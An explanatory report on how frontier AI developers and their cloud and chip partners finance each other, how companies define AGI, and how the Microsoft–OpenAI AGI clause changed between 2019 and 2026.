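# How frontier AI labs and their cloud and corporate partners set strategies toward AGI

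## What AI developers and their partners exchange

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though the companies trying to build it define it differently. Only a handful of them train frontier models, the most capable models of their day. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are the best-known developers that don't belong to a larger technology group. Bigger companies pay for much of their work, rent them computers and resell their models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google do the most of this, alongside the Japanese investor SoftBank and chipmakers such as Nvidia. Several of these partners also build AI models that compete with those of the developers they finance.

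### Why developers need partners

A frontier model costs money both to train and to run. Training uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and every customer request uses chips too. People in the industry call this computing capacity "compute" and often measure it in gigawatts of electric power, because the power supply at a site limits how many chips can run there. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

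For years, expenses far exceeded sales, and investors had to cover the difference. In 2025, Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion and had operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which draws on Reuters reports about a draft of the company's share prospectus.

That gap has since narrowed quickly. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit of $974 million, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). This was the only profitable quarter among those the company disclosed, and it still made an operating loss over the half-year. For Anthropic at least, losses no longer fully explain why developers need backers.

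Data centres take a long time to build, so a developer has to reserve capacity well before it knows what its customers will want. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, added up seven of Anthropic's infrastructure contracts to get a total of $630 billion, about 70% of which the company cannot cancel. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. It spent only $482 million on its own buildings and equipment over the same six months, so Claude runs almost entirely on other companies' machines.

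### Five things that change hands

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has studied three of these partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had together invested more than $20 billion by the time FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The report found that they had gained equity and revenue-sharing rights in return, and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The sums have grown enormously since then, but the kinds of exchange are much the same.

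The simplest exchange is cash for equity. A partner buys part of the developer, or lends it money through a convertible note, a loan that the lender can later swap for shares. The developer gets money it never has to repay out of sales, and the partner profits if the developer becomes more valuable. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google owned 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The two companies had invested roughly $51 billion and had an unrealized gain of about $260 billion. An equity stake does not always bring control. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no vote and belong mainly to "strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

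Compute is the largest item by value. The developer rents chips in the partner's data centres and usually promises to buy a minimum amount over several years. Most AI companies started on Nvidia's graphics processors, but Amazon and Google now design their own chips, Trainium and TPU, and want developers to use them. A developer that does so gets another source of scarce capacity, and the chip designer gets a demanding customer whose experience helps it improve the next generation. Amazon says its chip engineers and Anthropic's talk almost daily.

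Both sides take on serious risk. Anthropic owes Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity idle (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Its revenue could fall while those minimums stay fixed, because about 80% of it in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave at short notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The cloud partners take on their risk earlier, because they have to build capacity before they can charge for it. Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, and its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after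 disappointing 3Q results*).

An IP licence gives the partner a right to use the developer's models, code or research methods. It spares the partner the cost of inventing them and gives the developer something valuable to offer a backer. However, the developer risks equipping a future rival, and the partner may build products on rights that can expire. Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI long contained an AGI clause, under which reaching AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights. Such a licence provides much more than ordinary access. Amazon's engineers can build products with Claude, for instance, but using a running model doesn't in itself give them the code or the methods behind it.

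AI developers distribute their models through cloud marketplaces, the online catalogues where a cloud company's customers choose software and models. Amazon's is called Bedrock. A bank that already buys storage from Amazon can add Claude to the same account and bill without negotiating a new contract. This has become a main sales channel for Anthropic. Lichtenberg reported that cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud company earns a fee and keeps its customer. It also learns a good deal about a competitor's prices, a risk Anthropic has warned its investors about.

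A cloud company that sells many models also has limited reason to push any one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist within two or three years, with most businesses using several, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese-language account of Amazon's October earnings call.

Revenue share is a fixed percentage of one company's sales that it pays to the other. The partner benefits from growth even if it owns no stock. The developer owes nothing until it sells something, so this is less of a burden than a minimum compute bill, but it gives up part of every sale for as long as the contract lasts. A marketplace fee works in a similar way. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and records the cloud company's portion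 as a selling cost. In a hypothetical marketplace sale where the customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue but receive $80.

### Amazon and Anthropic in April 2026

An April 2026 agreement between Amazon and Anthropic combined several of these exchanges. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, on top of $8 billion from earlier years, and said it would invest up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met "certain commercial milestones". Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in return for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Amazon also agreed to offer Anthropic's full developer platform to AWS customers.

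Amazon's full $25 billion investment would cover a quarter of the $100 billion in spending, leaving at least $75 billion to come from customers and other investors. If Anthropic spent the $100 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay Amazon $10 billion a year. At that rate, the initial $5 billion would last six months and the full $25 billion two and a half years.

Amazon has covered a smaller share so far. Lichtenberg put its total investment at about $18 billion by the November listing. Subtracting the earlier $8 billion and the $5 billion from April leaves about $5 billion, so Amazon seems to have paid roughly a quarter of the promised $20 billion. That amount and April's $5 billion would together cover about 9% of the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic now owes Amazon.

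These percentages assume an even rate of spending, however, which is a simplification. Anthropic pays as Amazon delivers the capacity, so the early bills are probably smaller than the later ones, and Amazon's cash could cover more of the first few years than the percentages suggest. Adding up announcements can also count the same money twice. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, including about $15 billion that cloud companies had already pledged, $5 billion of it from Amazon in April.

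### Circular deals or supplier finance

Critics call such arrangements circular. Amazon invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays to rent Amazon's computers, and Amazon reports the rent as sales. Strong sales at AWS make the AI business look healthy, which helps Anthropic raise money at a higher valuation. Amazon then reports a profit on its stake, which came to $16.8 billion before tax in the first quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). An outsider looking at Amazon's results would struggle to tell how much of the growth came from customer demand for AI and how much came from Amazon's own money.

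The FTC found that AI developers had to spend a large proportion of cloud companies' investments on those same companies' services, Tech Monitor reported. Cape Fear Advisors found in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of the $34 billion in costs on an OpenAI income statement had gone to Microsoft, which is both a supplier and a shareholder.

Defenders answer that this is ordinary supplier finance. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have long helped their customers pay for what they buy. The supplier knows the product, expects the buyer to earn money with it, and charges for the risk. Another of Anthropic's deals follows this pattern closely. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are formal IOUs, instead of cash rent for chips. This lets Anthropic get its chips sooner but pay more for them later. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest,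 which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

Which description fits better depends on who ultimately pays. The supplier has merely helped a good customer get started if businesses and individuals buy enough AI to cover the rent, but has been paying for its own sales if they don't. For Anthropic, the evidence up to mid-2026 favours the defenders. Its second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion was about twice its compute costs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that by June 2026 the company had raised $141 billion in its history and still held about $131 billion, so investors' cash can't have paid for much of the computing it had used by then.

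There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, some of Anthropic's revenue comes from Amazon and Google, which are also its suppliers. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, estimated in June that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about 140% of what they had spent a year earlier. It said it would mark the company down materially if that figure fell below 120% with Google and Amazon excluded. Second, and more importantly, Anthropic has shown only that it can pay for the compute it used in early 2026, which is a small fraction of what it has promised to buy.

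Deals criticised as circular carry a risk even if every sale is genuine, because a partner that rents data centres to a company, lends to it and owns shares in it can lose in all three roles at once. If Anthropic's growth stalled, Amazon's shares in it would fall in value just as Amazon was looking for someone else to rent the data centres. Amazon's risk is also concentrated in a few customers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed AI computing contracts that includes some optional amounts, attributes $248 billion of Amazon's contracts to OpenAI and Anthropic. AWS's backlog of signed business stood at $578 billion in the autumn. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that these two young companies could account for around two-fifths of what AWS expects to collect.

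### Who funds, hosts and competes with whom

By late 2026 nearly all of these companies had more than one tie to each other. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of stock alongside the offering (Anthropic, 2026). All seven make, design or rent out chips. The table gives the main relationships as of December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other.

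| Company | Owns shares in | Hosts or supplies | Competes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI | Both, with its Nova models |
| Google | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, with Gemini |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic | Both, with its own models |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic | Chips for both | Amazon and Google, in AI chips |
| Broadcom | Anthropic | Chips for Anthropic | Nvidia, in AI chips |
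| Oracle | – | OpenAI | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, in cloud services |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | – | – |
| SpaceX | – | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, through its AI division |

A complete account of these exchanges would be much longer and hard to compile from public documents. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings that year with the US securities regulator and counted eighteen separate ties. Both sides named each other in only four of them, those with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data centre company Nscale. Anthropic's prospectus does not mention the cloud company Akamai, although Akamai has disclosed a commitment from Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion.

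## How developers define the goal

Amazon, Microsoft and the other partners have put these sums into companies that say they are working toward AGI but don't agree on what would count as AGI. The companies' definitions differ on what test a system must pass, who would decide that it had passed, and what would happen next. The last two points matter a great deal to a partner that wants to write the goal into a contract.

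### What each definition requires

The best-known definition is in OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A tool that needs a person to steer it at every step would not qualify, nor would one that only matches human workers. The Charter makes no exception for physical work, so on a plain reading nursing and bricklaying count as well as accounting. But it doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. The standard also changes as AI improves. If AI made translation almost free, translation would become a smaller part of economically valuable work, and the ability to do it would count for less toward meeting the definition.

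OpenAI has also used other wordings. *The OpenAI Mission*, a 2019 post by company founders Brockman and Sutskever, referred only to "automated systems", without requiring a high degree of autonomy. On a public page titled *Our vision for the future of AGI*, the company described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work.

The Charter doesn't specify how to determine whether AGI has been reached or who decides. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft later addressed both, first with a reported $100 billion profit test and then with an expert panel. In the Charter, OpenAI did promise that if another safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new principles in April 2026 that left this promise out, according to *OpenAI Rewrote Its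 Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), an unsigned blog post that also counted two mentions of AGI in the new principles, compared with twelve in the Charter. In *Our principles*, OpenAI still expects periods when it will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety before going further, but that is a weaker statement than a promise to stop competing with a rival.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" because he finds "AGI" imprecise and full of science-fiction associations. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It would use a computer as a remote worker does, with text, sound, video, a mouse and a keyboard, and could work alone on a task for days or weeks. It would have no body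 but could direct robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

Amodei's definition requires millions of copies of the model, which depends on data centres as much as software. A developer could train a clever enough model and still not have powerful AI because it lacked the chips to run that many copies. Amodei does not say who would judge whether the definition had been met. The rest of his essay is a forecast rather than a commitment. He suggests that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

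Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has tried to replace the single threshold with a scale. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at the laboratory, classifies systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale, which runs from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (better than every human). An "emerging" system at Level 1 is about as good as an unskilled person. Levels 2 to 4, "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso", correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, which for translation would mean people who can translate. The chess computer Deep Blue reached the virtuoso level as a narrow system but had little or no general ability.

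Morris and colleagues left out physical tasks and required general systems to be able to learn new skills. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging AGI". They thought "competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and that reaching it might bring rapid social change. However, they did not provide tests for placing a system on their scale. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, argues that this lack of empirical grounding makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress and for policymakers to govern it. It proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

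### A definition with a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed definition from outside the companies. It defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the field's claims; and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

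Hendrycks and colleagues based their measure of AGI on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists have given people mental tests for more than a century and studied which results rise and fall together. The theory sorts the abilities behind those results into broad groups, each containing narrower skills. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities and gave each 10% of a total score, where 100% would mean AGI. They then divided each ability into parts. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2% each.

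| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

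Both models scored zero for memory storage, which means that neither could keep learning from experience as a person does. Developers partly make up for this by giving a model a very large context window (the amount of material it can take into account at once) or by letting it search documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and do not accept them as a substitute for memory.

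Their scale also has a ceiling. The mathematics section goes up to calculus, and GPT-5 already got full marks, so a later model that solved famous open problems would score no higher in mathematics.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on memory storage would get nine points for speed, although it is doubtful whether a system that can't retain new information should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be crippled by "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores rather than just the total. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both models zero.

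The table compares the four definitions. Some partners use their own terms, such as Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" and the "artificial super intelligence" favoured by SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son.

| Definition | What the system must do | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Nobody named | A promise to help a rival that gets close first |
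| Anthropic's "powerful AI" | Exceed Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, in millions of fast copies | Nobody named | A forecast of very rapid scientific progress |
| *Levels of AGI* | Reach a given percentile of skilled adults across most non-physical tasks | Researchers, once they agree on tests | Possible rapid social change at the competent level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities | Anyone who runs the tests | Nothing, since it is only a measurement |

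### Testing the definitions on Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranks it first of 74 models on its page for *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model solved two open problems in black hole physics before its release and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. In 30 hours, it also turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

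Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). His test was whether it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer. He found its work often expert but "jagged", meaning that it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

Fable 5.2 does not meet the Charter's definition. Mollick excluded dealing with other people and the physical world, which he noted rules out most actual jobs, since using a computer is only one part of them. The Charter has no such exclusion. Fable's autonomy is also in doubt, even in AI research, where developers have good reason to use it. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% six months earlier, according to The Rundown AI's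 *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Fable 5.2, released three months later, may do better, but it would have to improve a lot to lead most of the work.

Fable meets some parts of Amodei's description of "powerful AI" better than others. Its results in physics and mathematics are good evidence that it meets the intellectual requirement, at least in those fields. It lacks some of the senses on Amodei's list because it takes in text and images and puts out only text. But it can write code that produces other kinds of output, which makes this less of a handicap. Mollick got a video this way with a single prompt. The requirement for millions of copies is harder to meet. At its highest setting, Fable cost Artificial Analysis $26.54 and took about 44 minutes per test task, so a million copies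 doing one such task each would cost about $26.5 million.

Fable probably belongs at or just below the competent level on Google DeepMind's scale. Mollick thought the model almost met his standard, which is close to the 50th percentile of skilled adults. A company that counts competent AGI as AGI could therefore announce that AGI has arrived without departing far from the scale.

Hendrycks and colleagues graded only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their test, but Fable's specifications put a rough limit on what it could score. Fable doesn't process sound, so it would get zero for auditory processing, where the older and weaker GPT-5 got 6%. Its context window holds a million tokens (words or parts of words), but they count that as working memory rather than long-term storage. If it also got zero for long-term storage, it could score at most 80%. The limit would fall to 73% if it did no better than GPT-5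 on speed, which seems likely because at its highest setting Fable takes almost four minutes to begin an answer. A grader who tested it together with speech software and saved notes might give it a higher score.

### OpenAI's narrower targets

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced plans for an AI system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. OpenAI planned to follow it with a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

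In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) made the automated researcher the first of three company goals in *Built for broad benefit*. The other two were to accelerate the economy and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They also described the 2028 target more cautiously, writing that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research in tandem with its own researchers. This could be true even if people still made all the important decisions.

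In the phrase "personal AGI," the old term refers to a product, which The Decoder described as an assistant for work and everyday life, connected to ChatGPT, a web browser and future devices. Altman and Pachocki gave no test for it and no date. OpenAI could sell successive versions without having to decide whether any of them had met a threshold for AGI.

The research target is easier to check. OpenAI announced on September 6, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached the intern goal on time. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time.

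OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed on November 18. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

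These numbers cast some doubt on the September announcement. An agent that fails at about two-thirds of day-long tasks when left alone will presumably fail more often at tasks lasting several days. But OpenAI's definition only requires that the system *can* do such tasks, and it allows people to direct the system. In the September report, OpenAI disclosed that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The claim is defensible, since human interns need help too, but the definition set no minimum success rate, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the target.

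The rise in success rates is also hard to interpret. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, EconoTimes noted. If they learned to avoid the tasks that agents do badly, the rate would go up even with the same model. Researchers clearly value the agents, though. Asked hypothetically, the median respondent among 101 people at OpenAI would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep them. Some of the researchers interviewed nonetheless complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment, The Rundown AI reported.

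Outside checks on such targets are limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up, according to The Rundown AI, although it had no controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, warns that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Research without a clear goal may be different. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports tests from August 2026 in which frontier agents still found it difficult. The paper calls its findings tentative and acknowledges that its research team is known for a particular position in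 this debate.

An automated AI researcher would have more serious consequences than the word "intern" suggests, because it could help build a better version of itself, a process known as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Commenting on OpenAI's September report, the programmer Simon Willison said of RSI at the company, "I think it's their new AGI" (Willison, 2026). OpenAI conceded in the report that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely, and said it would slow or stop development if it could not make its systems safe enough. Pachocki published an essay that weekend calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

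### Whether a vague goal is useful

The argument against planning around AGI is that a company ordering data centres years ahead needs to know how much computing its customers will buy, and it can't work that out from "AGI by 2030". Whether Fable 5.2 counts as AGI depends on the definition, but its sales would be the same either way.

Earlier milestones have also been poor guides to what happens next. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recalls that AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. People had discussed this milestone for decades, yet daily life went on, according to the company. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a test of AGI because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

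One argument for a loose definition is that a goal can be useful without being precise. In 2019, Brockman and Sutskever explained that OpenAI was creating a new legal structure to pursue its AGI mission, and in particular to raise more capital. Investors who disagreed about the definition could still agree that very capable general AI would be valuable. Similarly, a researcher who hopes to cure diseases and one who worries about AI safety can both join a company that is trying to build AGI, and a stricter definition might put one of them off. OpenAI has placed its loosest definition, "generally smarter than humans", on the same page as its pitch to job applicants.

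The reply is plausible but hard to prove. OpenAI and Anthropic raised enormous sums while talking about AGI or powerful AI, but they were also selling products with very fast-growing revenue, and nobody can say how much investors would have paid for the products alone. The reply also doesn't extend to contracts, where ambiguity that investors and employees can accept becomes a problem. Amazon tied its later payments to Anthropic to commercial milestones, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI had tied contractual rights to AGI.

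## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI included a clause about AGI in their 2019 contract and revised it several times over the next seven years. The revisions changed the test for AGI, who would decide whether it had been met, and which rights Microsoft would then lose. The companies published only parts of each version.

### The 2019 licence

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed the money for computing. OpenAI thought that covering its costs with a product would distract it from research, so it agreed instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) quotes the announcement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

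The deal let Microsoft sell OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology, but AGI itself would stay with OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit and had promised to use AGI for the benefit of humanity. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and that it was selling licences to pay for its work on AGI.

The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page document defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter. The contract is therefore as vague as the Charter about what counts as "most economically valuable work".

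Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 unless OpenAI's board decided that its AI could outsmart people, The Information reported. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this condition in 2019, because people in the industry considered AGI a fantasy. Court documents support that account. In January 2018, one Microsoft executive was struggling to find colleagues willing to sponsor a bigger deal with OpenAI, according to GeekWire. Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, had seen no sign that AGI was close when he visited OpenAI in 2017. Microsoft was giving up access to AGI, which its own experts considered remote, in exchange for a claim on technology it might be able to sell much sooner.

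In 2020, Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Sam Altman replied in a text message that Microsoft had received a copy of GPT-3 for its own products, but that OpenAI could still release its own work. Altman also said OpenAI had made the deal because it could not compete with DeepMind without "many billions of dollars".

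### The $100 billion profit test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and the two companies signed a new agreement. They kept the general definition of AGI and added a financial condition. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Willison quotes this wording from a December 2024 press report based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI capped its investors' profits at the time, and the cap for these early investors was about $100 billion in total. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's president projected a $92 billion return in a January 2023 memo to the board, so most of the $100 billion was probably Microsoft's.

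The new test made it much harder for OpenAI to get out of the contract. Under the 2019 wording, OpenAI could have built AGI and cut Microsoft off before Microsoft had earned much from its investment. The 2023 wording required OpenAI to first have systems capable of earning enough to pay Microsoft in full.

The $100 billion test still left room for argument, because a system could have the ability to generate that much without having earned any of it. OpenAI's board might have relied on a forecast, while Microsoft would presumably have insisted on actual profits. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. On Microsoft's likely reading, OpenAI had almost no chance of passing the test before 2030, when Microsoft's access was due to end anyway.

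The objection from Hendrycks and colleagues that a narrow technology can be hugely profitable also applies to this test. A developer could also build something very capable but make no profit because it spends all its revenue on computing.

Press reports disagree about how much Microsoft would have lost. The Information's account of the board's power implies that OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access entirely. But The Decoder cited a source who said Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If the source was right, the clause had lost much of its force by 2023.

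The companies were still fighting over the clause in 2025, when Microsoft was pushing to remove it. Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, according to OODA Loop's summary of a press report.

### The October 2025 agreement

OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, which gave Microsoft bargaining power. OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and to remove the limit on investors' returns. The companies signed a non-binding memorandum and then, on October 28, 2025, a final agreement. Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in the new corporation, worth roughly $135 billion. Nolan (2025) judged that Microsoft had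 also kept most of what it valued in the partnership.

OpenAI (2025) published the main terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would also lose much less if the panel confirmed it.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The 2019 licence had covered only pre-AGI technology. The only new exclusion was OpenAI's consumer hardware.

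Microsoft could use the confidential research methods behind OpenAI's models only until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The same limit applied to models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use, but not to the architecture and weights of other models (a model's design and the numbers it learns in training) or the code for running and fine-tuning them. After the panel verified AGI, Microsoft could therefore have kept running and adapting the models OpenAI sold, but it would no longer have been entitled to learn how OpenAI was making the next ones.

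Until AGI, Microsoft also kept an exclusive licence and the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. OpenAI could now develop products with other companies. Any that worked through an API had to run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but OpenAI could put non-API products on any cloud. It could also serve US national security customers from any cloud and release some models with downloadable weights.

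The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, however, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which seem to be ceilings on the amount of computing Microsoft could use to train a model. The companies gave no figure, saying only that the thresholds were "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models. Under such ceilings, Microsoft could use OpenAI's IP to build models bigger than the best of 2025, but it could not combine that IP with unlimited computing power to reach AGI first.

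OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In the same agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had required OpenAI to offer Microsoft the chance to supply new computing capacity before going to anyone else. OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with AWS soon after, in November.

The revenue share would last until the panel verified AGI, with payments spread "over a longer period of time". OpenAI did not give an end date. Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft* describes the new arrangement as 20% of revenue through 2032, two years longer than before.

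The panel attracted the most criticism. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* pointed out that the companies had named no members and published no criteria. It is also unclear whether the $100 billion test remained in effect. Both chief executives had dismissed the concept of AGI that year. Nadella said in February that claiming an AGI milestone for oneself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August.

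### The Amazon deal and the April 2026 amendment

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, which was to invest up to $50 billion. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft published *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026) to reassure people that the October terms still held. They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. The companies had never published that definition, so outsiders could not tell what exactly had stayed the same. Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, and its revenue share covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud companies.

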